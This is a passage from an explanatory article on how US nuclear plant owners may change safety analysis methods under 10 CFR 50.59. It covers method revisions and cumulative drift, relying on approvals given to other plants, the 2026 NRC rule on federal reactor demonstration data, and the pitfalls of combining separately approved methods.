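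A change can also be conservative for one result but not for another. Emergency pumps draw water from the bottom of the containment, and they need enough pressure at their inlets to stop the water from boiling inside them. Some analyses count containment pressure towards this requirement. In those analyses, a revised method that predicts higher containment pressure would be conservative for the building but non-conservative for the pumps. An owner who checked only the 50 psig limit would miss this, so the comparison has to cover every safety result that the changed element affects.

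### How close is "essentially the same"?

An owner may also make a change that moves the result away from the limit, provided the shift is so small that the old and new results are "essentially the same." In 1999, the NRC said this means the results must agree within the margin of error needed for that type of analysis. It also said the difference must be explainable as routine sensitivity of the calculation and must not affect whether the plant meets any limit.

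The clearest case is moving a program from a mainframe to a workstation. In the industry guidance's example, results from the two machines differ by less than 1%, which is the margin of error for that type of calculation, so the owner needs no approval. The 1% applies only to that example. The rule sets no figure, and the owner has to justify one for each type of analysis. Results from a less precise type of analysis can therefore shift further without review, which is awkward because a reviewer might have most to add there.

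A shift that is harmless at one plant may matter at another. If an old method gives 50.2 psig and a revised one gives 49.8, the results differ by less than 1%, but they aren't essentially the same because the revision has turned a failure into a pass. The NRC also said that it wanted to review changes that could affect whether performance is acceptable if the results were at their limiting values. An owner therefore cannot justify a large shift by showing that the plant's result is still far below the limit. The error rule's 50 °F threshold applies to every plant regardless of its margin for the same reason.

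The owner can show that two versions of a method agree by running both on the same plant conditions. Otherwise, a difference in the conditions could hide a difference between the versions. The Nuclear Energy Institute adds that the comparison should cover how results change over time as well as their peaks. Two methods may both predict a peak pressure of 45 psig while one predicts that the pressure stays high for much longer, which would matter for equipment that has to survive in the building.

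If changes are grouped, one can offset another, a problem the error rule handles by adding magnitudes. According to the NRC's inspection manual, owners must evaluate changes separately unless the changes are functionally dependent on each other, and may not use a conservative change to avoid review of another that needs it. If a new correlation adds 3 psi and an unrelated new assumption subtracts 3 psi, the net effect is zero, but the assumption still needs approval.

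### Elements and inputs

All of this applies only to the method. A value that describes the plant, such as a flow rate, a temperature, a pipe's dimensions or the time a valve takes to close, is an input. If an owner changes an input, the criterion on methods doesn't apply, but the other seven do. The elements of a method include its correlations, mathematical models, physical constants, assumptions within the program, allowances for uncertainty and statistical treatment of results. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the 1.2 multiplier on the 1971 decay-heat figures as one example.

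The distinction between elements and inputs matters because a change to an element that moves a result away from the limit needs approval, unless the shift is negligible, while a change to an input that does the same is usually welcome. The table summarises several cases from the 1999 notice.

| Change | What it changes | Approval first? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the damping value for pipes in an earthquake from 0.5% to 2% | Element | Yes |
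| Count 5 psi of containment pressure towards the pressure at a pump's inlet | Element | Yes |
| Ignore instrument error and use nominal readings | Element | Yes |
| Install a different instrument and use its own error range | Input | Not under the criterion on methods |
| Accept 500 gallons per minute from pumps described as delivering 700 | Input | Not if the plant still meets its limits and the other criteria |

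In the two rows on instruments, the error range is a fact about the plant, so it changes when the owner installs a different instrument. The decision to allow for that error is part of the method. Changing either one might alter the same number in the same input file, but only a change to the decision needs approval for a change of method.

Damping, which measures how quickly a vibration dies away, is harder to classify. The NRC treats it as an element of the method, though one could call it a physical property of the pipe and so an input. A higher value reduces the calculated stress, and an owner may use 2% without approval only by adopting an approved method that allows it, along with all of that method's other assumptions.

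Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance, a value that looks like an input is part of the method if the method prescribes how to choose it, or if the NRC accepted the method because that value was pessimistic. For example, reviewers might have accepted a rough model of heat transfer because the analyst also assumed unusually hot cooling water. Replacing the assumed temperature with the measured one would remove the reason for accepting the model. If an owner has chosen a value more pessimistic than the method requires, though, reducing it to the required level changes only an input. An engineer therefore needs to know both what the method contains and why the reviewers accepted it.

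The criterion also applies only to methods that the safety analysis report describes, outlines or summarises, and that the owner uses to establish the design or in the safety analyses. It excludes documents that the report only lists as references. It also excludes exploratory studies until the owner relies on the new method to show that the plant meets a requirement. Whether the criterion applies to a change therefore depends on how much detail somebody put in the report, perhaps decades ago. Two plants could use the same method but have different freedom to change it because only one plant's report names a particular correlation.

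### San Onofre and the 2019 clarification

One sentence in the industry guidance made the test unclear for almost two decades. The NRC clarified it after replacement steam generators failed at the San Onofre plant in California. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. A tube in one of the replacements leaked in January 2012. Neither of the plant's two remaining reactors ran again, and the owner announced in 2013 that it would close them permanently.

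An owner who replaces a steam generator may also adopt a new way of calculating how it behaves, and section 50.59 requires separate evaluations of the hardware and the method. Whether a design is sound does not depend on whether the method used to analyse it has been approved.

The NRC endorsed NEI 96-07 in November 2000 through Regulatory Guide 1.187. The May 2019 revision of that guide, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59 "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"*, cites a staff report of 6 March 2015 on the lessons of San Onofre, in which the staff identified a need to clarify the guidance on departures from a method. The revision's account of this history does not attribute the leak there to a change of method.

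The troublesome sentence allowed an owner to use a revised method if its results were essentially the same as, or more conservative than, those of either the previous revision or another method that the NRC had accepted. This mixed the test for changing an element with the test for switching methods, so an owner could have chosen the more lenient comparison. Suppose the method in a plant's safety analysis report gives 45 psig, a method the NRC accepted for some other purpose gives 40, and the owner's revised method gives 41. The revision is non-conservative compared with 45 and needs approval, but it looks conservative compared with 40, even though the NRC has not reviewed the revision or approved the other method for this plant.

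The 2019 guide describes two separate ways to justify a revision. An owner may justify it as a change to an element of the method, in which case the results must be conservative or essentially the same. Or the owner may justify it as a switch to a method that the NRC has approved for the intended application, in which case it doesn't matter in which direction the results change. The 2021 inspection manual makes the same distinction.

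The guide also corrected a similar shortcut for new types of accident. The industry guidance could be read as saying that a new accident needs no approval if its effects are milder than those of an accident already in the safety analysis report. That makes sense for a small pipe break when the report already covers a larger one, but not when the two accidents affect the plant in different ways, because the existing analysis then doesn't represent the new accident. The NRC's clarification requires the accidents to be related before an owner compares their severity.

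### Whether small changes can add up

The phrase "previous revision" in the same sentence raised another problem. The NRC's draft revised guide, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2016), states that an owner must compare results with those of the method currently described in the safety analysis report. A draft does not represent a final staff position, but the rule's text supports the point because it defines a departure by reference to the method described in the updated report.

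An owner who skips versions of a method may need approval even if no single revision changes the result by more than the margin of error. Suppose that margin is 1% and a vendor issues a series of revisions, each of which lowers the calculated containment pressure by 0.8%. (The revisions are hypothetical, but the starting pressure of 45 psig comes from the industry's example.) An owner whose report describes revision 3 and who wants to use revision 7 has to compare it with revision 3, not revision 6. The calculated pressure falls by 3.2%, to about 43.6 psig, so the owner needs approval.

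An owner who adopts every revision as it comes out instead compares each one with the revision before it. Revision 4 is within 1% of revision 3, so the owner adopts it without approval and describes it in the safety analysis report. The next comparison starts from revision 4, even before the owner sends in the next update, because under paragraph (c)(3) of the eCFR text the report counts as already including changes made under section 50.59. After 15 revisions, the calculated peak is 39.9 psig. Under the industry guidance, a fall from 45 to 40 psig in a single step is a departure.

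Comparing each change with the current method ensures only that each step starts from the version the owner last adopted, so it does not prevent drift. This moving baseline suits hardware, because the NRC wanted owners to judge each change against the plant as it is now. A pump scrapped ten years ago is no longer a useful comparison. But engineers can often still run a superseded version of a calculation, so it can remain a useful comparison.

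The definition of "essentially the same" offers some protection, because each difference must be explainable as routine sensitivity. If each revision randomly raised or lowered the result by 0.8%, the typical net shift after 15 revisions would be about 3%, and 15 falls in a row would occur about once in 33,000 such series. An inspector who saw that pattern could reasonably refuse to call it routine. But each evaluation covers only one change, so somebody has to notice the series. The pattern can arise without bad faith, because owners are more likely to pay for refinements that gain margin than for ones that lose it.

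NRC guidance limits how far small changes to a plant can add up when the result is a radiation dose, but it sets no comparable limit on a series of small changes to a method. The inspection manual counts an increase in dose as minimal only if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the existing dose and the regulatory limit, and only if the total stays within a lower guideline value. In one example, the calculated thyroid dose from a fuel-handling accident is 50 rem, the limit is 300 and the guideline is 75. One change can add at most 25 rem, which brings the dose to the guideline. After that, the owner has no room for further increases larger than about 0.1 rem, an amount the NRC regards as calculation error.

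The error rule for loss-of-coolant accidents uses a running total, under which 15 shifts of 0.8% would add up to 12%. The NRC also considered tracking cumulative effects when it revised section 50.59. It proposed that owners report how each change affected margins and the probability and consequences of accidents, because it worried that many minimal increases might together become unacceptable. Commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary. The Commission dropped the proposal in 1999, reasoning that the final criteria and the existing duty to update the safety analysis report made the extra work unwarranted.

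A narrower requirement would deal with drift in methods. The owner could keep the last version the NRC reviewed and run it on the same accident whenever a new revision appears. If the new result were further from the limit than the old version's by more than the margin of error, the owner would ask for approval, however small the latest step was. This would usually take one extra calculation, though it would be harder where the old program no longer runs on available computers. The owner would occasionally have to submit harmless revisions to the NRC. In the example above, the owner would have to ask at the second revision, when the total reached 1.6%. The approved version would then become the new baseline.

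## Switching to a method approved for another use or plant

An owner who wants a less pessimistic result can also get one by replacing the whole method. Under Section 50.59, a change to one element of a method needs NRC approval unless the results are conservative or essentially the same. But the owner may switch to another method, even if the results become less conservative, if the NRC has approved that method "for the intended application". In 1999 and 2000 the NRC and the nuclear industry argued over whether an approval given to one plant could meet this test at another.

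### Why the new result may be less conservative

In the containment example, the owner needs NRC approval to use a revised formula that lowers the calculated peak pressure from 45 psig to 40. If the owner instead adopts a complete method that the NRC has already approved for this accident in this type of plant, it needs no further approval, even if that method also gives 40 psig.

The difference is that NRC reviewers have examined the second method as a whole and found it conservative enough for this use. The old result of 45 psig shows only how pessimistic the earlier method was. If the new result had to be at least as high, owners would have to keep using older, cruder methods unless they asked the NRC to repeat a review it had already done.

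This gives an owner a reason to describe a favourable change to one element as a new method. *Summary of November 2, 1999, Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI)* (McKenna, 1999) includes several examples from NRC staff that show the difficulty. One concerns the assumption that some of the radioactive iodine in a steam generator stays in the water instead of escaping with the steam. The staff accepted this for generators with U-shaped tubes but not for once-through generators, which turn nearly all their water into steam. In another example, some reactors discharge steam after an accident through a pool of water, which traps radioactive material. The staff accepted credit for this trapping within an overall method that followed the NRC's review plan, but might not accept it as a separate factor. An owner who copies only the favourable assumption has changed an element, so the change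 needs approval if it lowers the calculated dose.

### Did the approval have to be generic?

When the NRC published the revised rule in October 1999, it explained that the method had to be "generically approved for the type of facility using it". A topical report approved for a whole class of reactors would qualify, but a method that the NRC had accepted in a single plant's licence amendment would not. The rule itself does not contain the word "generically", and the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted owners to be able to rely on approvals given to other plants. The NRC and the institute met to discuss this on 2 November.

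According to McKenna, the NRC staff were most concerned about what a plant-specific review leaves out. Reviewers examine a method only as far as the plant's request requires, and they write their safety evaluation accordingly. Suppose plant A's licence does not require an analysis of a break in the main feedwater line, which supplies water to the steam generators. The staff approve A's method for its other accidents without commenting on this one. An analyst at plant B, which is otherwise identical, finds no restriction in the evaluation and uses the method for a feedwater line break, although nobody has shown that it works for that accident.

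Reviewers may also accept a weak element because something else in the plant's analysis compensates for it. In the staff's example, plant A receives approval for a modified heat-transfer correlation after the reviewers check its other assumptions about heat sources and losses. They may not record this reasoning, because the safety analysis report already describes those assumptions. To use invented numbers, if A's other assumptions overstate the peak pressure by 6 psi and the new correlation understates it by 4 psi, the result is 2 psi too high. If plant B's other assumptions overstate it by only 1 psi, the same correlation makes B's result 3 psi too low. The analyst at B knows that the NRC accepted the correlation but may not know that the approval depended on A's other assumptions.

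The NRC staff cited recent cases in which owners had misused codes that the agency had accepted for other purposes. They considered the risk of misuse especially high for general-purpose programs such as RELAP and RETRAN. The Nuclear Energy Institute replied that these mistakes came from a lack of understanding and could have happened with a generic approval too. The staff agreed but said an error is less likely when reviewers write the approval to specify where the method applies.

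The institute also argued that owners should be responsible for showing that a method suits their plant, as they already were for many other changes. It pointed out that the NRC allowed plants to adopt certain quality assurance arrangements it had approved for others, and was moving towards doing the same for changes to technical specifications. Generic reviews were slow and took up staff time on both sides. The institute accepted that owners would have to adopt a method with all its conditions, not just the favourable parts, and would still need prior approval to change any method named in the technical specifications.

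The staff has the stronger argument about the documents, because even a competent reader cannot reliably reconstruct a reason that the reviewers never wrote down. The institute has the stronger argument about the users, because a generic report helps only an owner who follows its conditions. Limiting owners to generic reports would also have ruled out many methods that were suitable for a near-identical plant.

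### The settlement

By the end of the November meeting, the staff had said they might accept methods without generic approval if suitable guidance set out how an owner should justify their use. The institute submitted revised guidance in February 2000. In April the NRC issued a draft regulatory guide, DG-1095, which concluded that owners need not be limited to generically approved methods, provided they followed the industry guidance with two clarifications. The NRC endorsed the industry guidance in November 2000.

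An owner who relies on another plant's approval first has to find out what the NRC approved. The staff's list of conditions, which McKenna attached to her summary, included the type of analysis, how the other plant applied the method, that plant's physical configuration and any restrictions in its licensing basis (the requirements and commitments under which it operates). The owner then has to show that every limitation fits its own plant and use the method within all of them. Under this test, the owner may not combine parts of several approved methods.

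The licensing basis matters because two plants with the same equipment may have to assume different failures. For example, one plant may have to assume that it loses power from the grid during an accident, while the other does not. If that assumption affects the result, the second plant cannot adopt the first plant's method and leave the assumption out. An owner also cannot switch methods to bring in a more lenient assumption from elsewhere, such as ignoring the failure of a single safety component.

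Physical differences are harder to judge. In some reactors, water flows up through the gap between the plates around the core and the barrel that encloses them, and in others it flows down. An analyst could adapt a method from one design to the other with a simple change to the input. The staff asked whether the adapted method would still count as NRC-approved, and how far the analyst should search for other differences.

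Under the industry's draft, the owner would have asked whether a difference was "material to the NRC approval basis". The NRC objected in DG-1095 that an owner would struggle to answer this, because a plant-specific evaluation may not record the whole basis. It proposed asking instead whether the difference is relevant to the results. If it is, the method does not count as approved for the second plant, and the owner must treat any adaptation as a change to an element. DG-1095 applied the same test to "slight modifications" of an approved method.

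The NRC's question is easier to answer because the owner can calculate the effect. For the gap around the core, the analyst can run the model with the water flowing each way and compare the peaks. But if the model's developers tested it only with upward flow, a small calculated difference may mean either that the direction is unimportant or that the model represents downward flow badly. The owner therefore needs evidence from outside the calculation, such as test data for the design with downward flow.

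### Showing that the user is competent

The staff's first condition for relying on another plant's approval concerned the people who would run the calculation. The owner had to follow the qualification process in Generic Letter 83-11, Supplement 1. A generic letter is a notice that the NRC sends to many plants at once. William Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations, told the Commission in *Proposed NRC Generic Letter 83-11, Supplement 1* (1999) that the agency had found errors in analyses with large, complex codes were more likely to come from the user than from the code.

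Under the original letter of 1983, many owners showed their competence by submitting topical reports. These took a lot of work to prepare and review, and the NRC usually gave them low priority. Under the supplement, an owner could instead qualify by setting up a programme, notifying the NRC at least three months before first using the method in a licensing application, and keeping the records ready for an audit. The NRC accepted an owner as qualified if it committed to following the guidelines.

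The owner writes procedures for applying the code, including every restriction in the developer's report and the NRC's safety evaluation. Someone who developed the code, or has already qualified on it, trains the new users to prepare the input, interpret the output and recognise the code's limits. The users then compare their calculations with suitable data, such as measurements from the reactor's start-up tests or results from a more detailed code or the existing analysis, and must justify any significant or unexpected deviation in a report. The owner must also assess the developer's updates and tell the developer about any errors it finds, which is one way that owners of other plants learn about them.

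The comparison calculations test whether these people can get sensible results, which the NRC's original review of the code did not test. They do not show that the code suits a new purpose. The supplement covered only codes that the NRC had approved generically or had otherwise accepted as part of a plant's licensing basis, and excluded new methods and changes to existing ones. Two companies, Studsvik of America and Centerior Energy, asked the NRC to define when an update to a code is large enough to need review. The staff replied that the subject was too complex for a general answer at that time.

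Duke Power asked the NRC to remove restrictions that limited some methods to plants operated or supported by the company that had submitted them. The staff replied that the supplement would remove these restrictions, but that all other limitations would still apply. This distinction is sensible because the NRC might have limited a method to its original owner only because no other engineers had shown that they could use it. Other engineers can meet this requirement through training and comparison calculations, but those cannot satisfy a limit on pressure or fuel type.

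The NRC had published the supplement for comment in 1995 but held it back because of problems at the Maine Yankee plant, whose owner had failed to follow some of the restrictions in the NRC's evaluation of a loss-of-coolant code. The staff concluded that the supplement already dealt with the problem, because it required owners to follow all such restrictions, and that it did not apply to loss-of-coolant codes anyway. The first reason is not very convincing, since Maine Yankee's owner already had the restrictions and did not follow them. The requirements to write the restrictions into working procedures and train users in them address the problem better. The case also supports the Nuclear Energy Institute's argument that a written list of conditions by itself does not prevent misuse.

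### One program at several plants

GOTHIC, a program that calculates pressures and temperatures in containments and other parts of a plant, shows how much "the intended application" of the same software can vary. The undated list *50.59 SERs* gives 11 uses of GOTHIC between 1999 and 2014, with the NRC's document number for each. The table shows five of them.

| Plant | Year | Version | What the owner analysed |
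|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert Cliffs 1 and 2 | 2002 | Not stated | Containment pressure and temperature |
| Cooper | 2004 | 7.0 | Conditions in the reactor building after pipe breaks, for testing equipment |
| Palisades | 2005 | 7.1 | Containment response to loss-of-coolant accidents and steam line breaks |
| Turkey Point 3 and 4 | 2008 | Not stated | Loss of cooling with the reactor vessel's upper internals in place or removed |
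| Robinson 2 | 2013 | 8.0 | Containment pressure and temperature |

The list's descriptions show that the documents are the owners' own notices and reports under section 50.59, although "SER" normally stands for the NRC's safety evaluation report and the list has a column headed "Date of Approval". An engineer at another plant who took the list as 11 NRC approvals of GOTHIC would be relying on other owners' judgements.

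The list omits which earlier approval, if any, each owner relied on, but the rule and guidance show what an owner in Robinson's position would have to establish. Suppose the plant's safety analysis report describes an older program that gives a peak containment pressure of 45 psig, and GOTHIC gives 40. Because the new result is lower, the owner needs an NRC safety evaluation that accepts GOTHIC for containment pressure after the same type of accident. If the evaluation concerns another plant, the owner compares the two containments, their cooling equipment and the failures each plant must assume. An evaluation of GOTHIC for rooms outside the containment would not be enough, and an evaluation for containment pressure would not cover Turkey Point's analysis of lost cooling.

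If the NRC evaluated version 7.0 and the owner wants to use 8.0, the owner must also show that the approval still applies. Suppose 7.0 gives 40 psig and 8.0 gives 39.9, which is close enough to count as essentially the same. The owner could adopt 7.0 as an approved method and then justify 8.0 as a small change to it. The owner could not justify 8.0 by comparing it directly with the old program, because 39.9 psig is well below the old program's 45. The order of the steps therefore affects whether the owner needs approval, even though the final calculation is the same.

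The owner must also check the program's inputs. Containment pressure depends on how much steam and water escape from the broken pipe and how much energy they carry, which may come from a separate calculation. At the 1999 meeting, NRC staff described an owner that had analysed this release with a method different from the one in its safety analysis report, without prior NRC review. The new method assumed that the escaping steam carried more liquid water out of the steam generator, which reduced the heat reaching the containment. Approval of GOTHIC for the containment would not have covered this assumption.

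### Evidence from another agency's reactors

Only the NRC's own approvals count under Section 50.59, so the Department of Energy's acceptance of a method doesn't let an owner switch to it without prior NRC approval, even for an identical reactor. In October 2026, the NRC adopted a rule on how applicants for new commercial licences can use evidence from other agencies' reactors. The other agency's authorisation supports the applicant's case, but the NRC still reviews the application and makes its own decision.

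President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 required a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) had tested and shown to work safely. Under the order, the NRC was to review only the risks from the new use, not those that the department had already addressed. The NRC published its proposal in the Federal Register on 2 April 2026. Existing rules gave applicants two ways to show that a new type of reactor performs its safety functions, and the proposal added a third, based on information from a reactor that one of the departments had authorised and tested. In the final rule, the NRC described this as an "additional means" of making the case. The rule takes effect on 25 November 2026, according to *Up & Atom*, a blog by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

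The proposal required an applicant to identify how the earlier authorisation meets NRC regulations and to address any change in the design, how it works, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind its safety analysis. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must still identify such differences under the final rule. Suppose a small reactor runs safely for one year at a remote military base and a company wants to run the same design for five years near a town. The test results may support the claim that the cooling system works, but they provide little evidence about fuel in its fifth year, whose properties may have changed with use, or about the radiation dose to people living nearby.

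The NRC received 136 comment submissions. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, said the existing licensing routes were slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department. Opponents argued that classified data could put parts of the safety case beyond civilian oversight, and that the two departments might accept different levels of risk or containment arrangements. Some feared that the rule would lower safety standards.

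The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) welcomed the NRC's promise not to "rubber stamp" other agencies' approvals. It still wanted the rule to state explicitly that an earlier authorisation may inform the NRC's safety finding but cannot replace it.

The NRC added a subsection confirming that the safety standards had not changed. It also replied that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review", FedScoop reports. This answers the objection that another agency could make the decision, but it is less clear how much of the earlier analysis NRC staff will check themselves. In the April proposal, the NRC expected to save money by not repeating the other department's technical reviews where they overlapped with its own. The NRC can make its own decision using someone else's calculations, but it may then miss an error in them. The staff's 1999 objection also applies here,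 because a department that reviewed a demonstration reactor had no reason to record where its conclusions would stop being valid for a commercial plant.

Final staff guidance on the relevant NRC requirements took effect on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). Applicants do not have to use it. How well the rule works will depend partly on whether reviewers have the time and experience to find differences an applicant missed. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost some of its most experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time positions.

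## Combining separately approved methods

An owner who switches to another approved method under section 50.59 has to adopt all of it. But most safety analyses combine several methods. One program may calculate how water flows through the core, a formula may give how much heat the water can carry away, and a second program may calculate the temperature inside the fuel. These parts may come from different companies and have separate approvals. This raises the question of what remains to review once the NRC has approved every part.

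The reasoning behind that question is short. The NRC has approved method A and it has approved method B, so A used with B must be approved too. This doesn't follow from the two approvals alone, because neither review examined the pair. It needs four more premises:

- The joint use lies within the range of plants, events and conditions for which the NRC approved each method.
- Any quantity that passes from A to B means the same thing in both.
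- If A errs on the safe side, its error is still on the safe side after B has used the result.
- Tests cover the two methods working together, including any effect that each has on the other.

Engineers can often show that all four hold for a particular pair, but they need evidence about the pair to do so.

### Where two approvals overlap

Each approval has its own limitations and conditions, and a combination has to satisfy both sets. Suppose method A is valid for pressures from 1,000 to 2,300 psi and method B from 1,750 to 2,400 psi. The pair is valid only from 1,750 to 2,300 psi. If an accident starts at 2,250 psi and the pressure falls to 1,200 psi, A covers the whole accident, but the pair covers only the part before the pressure drops below 1,750 psi. Real approvals restrict several things at once, such as pressure, flow, steam content and fuel geometry, so even two broad approvals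 may overlap very little.

A method's purpose must also match the one the NRC approved it for. In one of the Nuclear Energy Institute's examples, the NRC has approved using a computer code to analyze a steam line break and calculate stresses in components. An owner who wants to use the same code and analysis to calculate the containment temperature needs prior approval, unless the NRC has already accepted the method for that purpose too.

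Combining methods often creates a new purpose of this kind unintentionally. Reviewers judge a method mainly by its final results, but the next method in the chain may need an intermediate quantity. For example, the NRC described to its reviewers a code that predicted cladding temperatures well during reflooding but got the proportion of steam wrong. The code might deserve approval for predicting temperatures, but another program that took its steam fractions as input would start from bad data.

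### When one name covers two quantities

An example from fuel cooling shows why the second premise can fail even when both methods use the same name and units for a quantity.

In a pressurised-water reactor, small bubbles form on the fuel rods and carry heat away efficiently. If a rod gives off too much heat for the water around it, a continuous film of steam forms on its surface. The film insulates the rod, and its temperature may rise enough to damage the cladding. The heat flux at which the film starts to form is the critical heat flux. Dominion's *Qualification of the ABB-NV and WLOP CHF Correlations* (2013) explains that nobody can predict this value from first principles, so engineers fit a formula, called a correlation, to experiments on electrically heated rods. They then calculate the departure from nucleate boiling ratio, or DNBR:

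DNBR = predicted critical heat flux / actual heat flux

A higher ratio is safer, so the acceptance limit here is a minimum. It is above 1.0 because the correlation has some scatter. Engineers set the limit so that a rod at the limit has at least a 95% probability of avoiding the steam film, with 95% confidence in that figure.

The correlation uses the mass flow and the proportion of steam in the narrow channel beside the hottest rod. The experimenters measure the pressure, the inlet temperature and the average flow through the whole bundle of rods. A program called a subchannel code then calculates the conditions in each channel. The developers fit the correlation to these calculated values, so "local flow" in the correlation means local flow as that code calculates it.

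If the code understates the flow in the hottest channel by 5%, the fitted formula compensates for the error and still matches the experiments. Replacing the code with a more accurate one would give the formula a higher flow. Because more flow usually raises the critical heat flux, the old formula would then predict too high a value and make the rod look safer than it is.

### ABB's correlations in Westinghouse's code

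Westinghouse proposed a combination of this kind in June 2003. The NRC had approved two correlations, ABB-NV and ABB-TV, for fuel designed by Combustion Engineering, another reactor vendor. It had approved them for use with a subchannel code called TORC, with a limit of 1.13. The NRC had also approved a different subchannel code, VIPRE-01, with Westinghouse's own correlations. Westinghouse wanted to use the ABB correlations with VIPRE-01 instead of TORC.

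The NRC's draft safety evaluation of March 2004 describes the evidence. Westinghouse ran VIPRE-01 on all the experiments used to develop and validate the two correlations. Westinghouse modelled each test section as the TORC analysts had, with the same measured pressures, temperatures, flows and heat fluxes. It kept VIPRE-01's own formulas for steam-water mixtures and for flow between channels, but treated turbulent mixing as in TORC.

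For each test point, Westinghouse divided the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. A limit of 1.13 corresponds to a ratio of 1/1.13, or 0.885. At any point with a lower ratio, the steam film formed at a lower heat flux than the limit allows for.

| Correlation and code | Test points in range | Points below 0.885 | Share below |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB-NV with TORC | 715 | 18 | 2.5% |
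| ABB-NV with VIPRE-01 | 718 | 19 | 2.6% |
| ABB-TV with TORC | 296 | 5 | 1.7% |
| ABB-TV with VIPRE-01 | 296 | 5 | 1.7% |

All four shares are well below 5%, which leaves some allowance for the limited number of tests. With VIPRE-01, ABB-NV had a slightly higher average ratio and slightly more scatter, but the effect on the limit was negligible.

The three additional ABB-NV points show that the codes disagree a little. The experiments were the same, but VIPRE-01 calculated slightly different local conditions, which brought three more points inside the correlation's approved range. So whether a calculation is within that range depends partly on which code the analyst uses.

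The staff accepted the combination on three conditions: the limit must stay at 1.13, calculations must stay within the correlations' existing range, and the VIPRE-01 model must remain consistent with the one used to analyse the test data. The last condition prevents analysts from changing how the code represents the core, which could change the calculated local flow and invalidate the comparison. Westinghouse also committed to using the correlations only for Combustion Engineering fuel designs.

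The draft evaluation states that coupling the correlations with VIPRE-01 does not change the approved methodology. It treats the work as user qualification under Generic Letter 83-11, Supplement 1, because neither the form of the correlations nor their limit had changed. That describes the outcome fairly, but nobody could have known the limit would stay the same until Westinghouse repeated the analysis. If the repeated analysis had shown that a limit of 1.18 was necessary, a plant with a calculated ratio of 1.30 would have had a margin of 0.12 instead of 0.17.

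### Whether a pessimistic result stays pessimistic

Reviewers often accept a rough method because its errors are on the safe side. But those errors can become unsafe when methods are combined, depending on how the next method uses the result.

A containment analysis method might deliberately overstate how quickly heat leaves the fuel after a pipe break. This is pessimistic for the containment, because more energy escapes as steam and raises the pressure. But it also makes the calculated fuel cool too soon, so if an owner used the same heat-transfer figures in a fuel analysis, the assumption that had justified the method's approval would cause the analysis to understate the danger to the fuel.

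Sometimes neither extreme is the pessimistic one. For instance, the largest pipe break isn't always the worst for every result, and a medium value from A may produce the highest temperature in B. Passing only A's upper bound to B would then miss the worst case. The analyst can check by running B with several values across A's range of uncertainty, which usually takes much less work than revalidating either method.

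### Illustration: two bounds at 95%

Many modern methods give a bound with a stated probability instead of a deliberately pessimistic value. Suppose A's bound holds with probability 0.95 and so does B's. Each fails with probability 0.05. In the worst case the two failures never coincide, so the chance that at least one bound fails is 0.10. All that the owner can guarantee is

P(both hold) ≥ 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90

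If the failures are independent, the probability that both bounds hold is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, barely above the guaranteed 0.90. It reaches 0.95 only if the two bounds always fail together. With five methods, the guarantee falls to 0.75, or about 0.77 if failures are independent. To guarantee 0.95 for a pair, the owner could require 0.975 from each method.

The same arithmetic applies to the confidence level. A limit set at 95% probability with 95% confidence may achieve less than 95% probability because the test sample happened to be favourable. With two such limits, the owner can guarantee only 90% confidence that both achieve 95% probability.

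The chance that the final temperature stays within its calculated bound can be higher than 90%. Suppose the total error is the sum of an error from A and an error from B, which are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. A 95% bound allows 1.645σ for each, so adding the two bounds allows 3.29σ. The total error has a standard deviation of √2σ, or about 1.41σ, so the allowance is 2.33 standard deviations, which covers about 99% of cases. Even if the two errors always rose and fell together, adding the bounds would cover 95%.

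So 0.90 is a guaranteed minimum for both bounds holding, and adding bounds can be more cautious than necessary. The lower figure matters when the errors have rare but very large values, or when the methods interact in a more complicated way than addition. It also matters when the safety claim has two parts, for example that both the temperature and the oxidation of the cladding stay within their limits.

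A developer can avoid stacking bounds by combining the uncertainties first and then setting one limit. *Statistical core design methodology using the VIPRE thermal-hydraulics code* describes a method from Penn State that does this. The method combines the scatter in the test data with the computational uncertainties of the VIPRE model and a new correlation, and produces a limit of 1.18. But it applies only to one VIPRE model with a fixed layout of coolant channels, so an owner who rearranged the channels could not simply keep that limit.

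### Illustration: errors that cancel

Suppose method A calculates part of a temperature rise and overestimates it by 40 °F, while method B calculates the rest and underestimates it by 40 °F. The errors cancel, so if the true peak temperature is 2,170 °F, the pair also gives 2,170 °F. Engineers validated the two methods together, and the combined results match experiments very well.

Someone then replaces A with an exact code. The 40 °F overestimate disappears but B's underestimate remains, so the new total is 2,130 °F. The calculation now shows a 70 °F margin to the 2,200 °F limit, but the plant's actual margin is only 30 °F. The new code is better than A in any test of that code alone, and B is unchanged.

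The earlier validation was correct for the original pair, but it gave no assurance about B combined with another method. Separate-effects tests on B would show that its results are too low, and repeating the integral tests with the new pair would show that the total is wrong. An owner who relied on the old integral tests and on separate-effects tests of the new code would have evidence for both methods and still miss the error.

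The US rules on changes would partly address this. For a loss-of-coolant accident, a shift of 40 °F is below the 50 °F threshold, so the owner would only have to mention it in the annual report, unless it and other changes together exceeded the threshold. Section 50.59 is stricter for the calculations it covers, such as containment pressure. Replacing A would change an element of the method and move the result away from the limit, so the owner would need approval unless the shift was negligible. The reviewer would then have a reason to ask where the difference came from.

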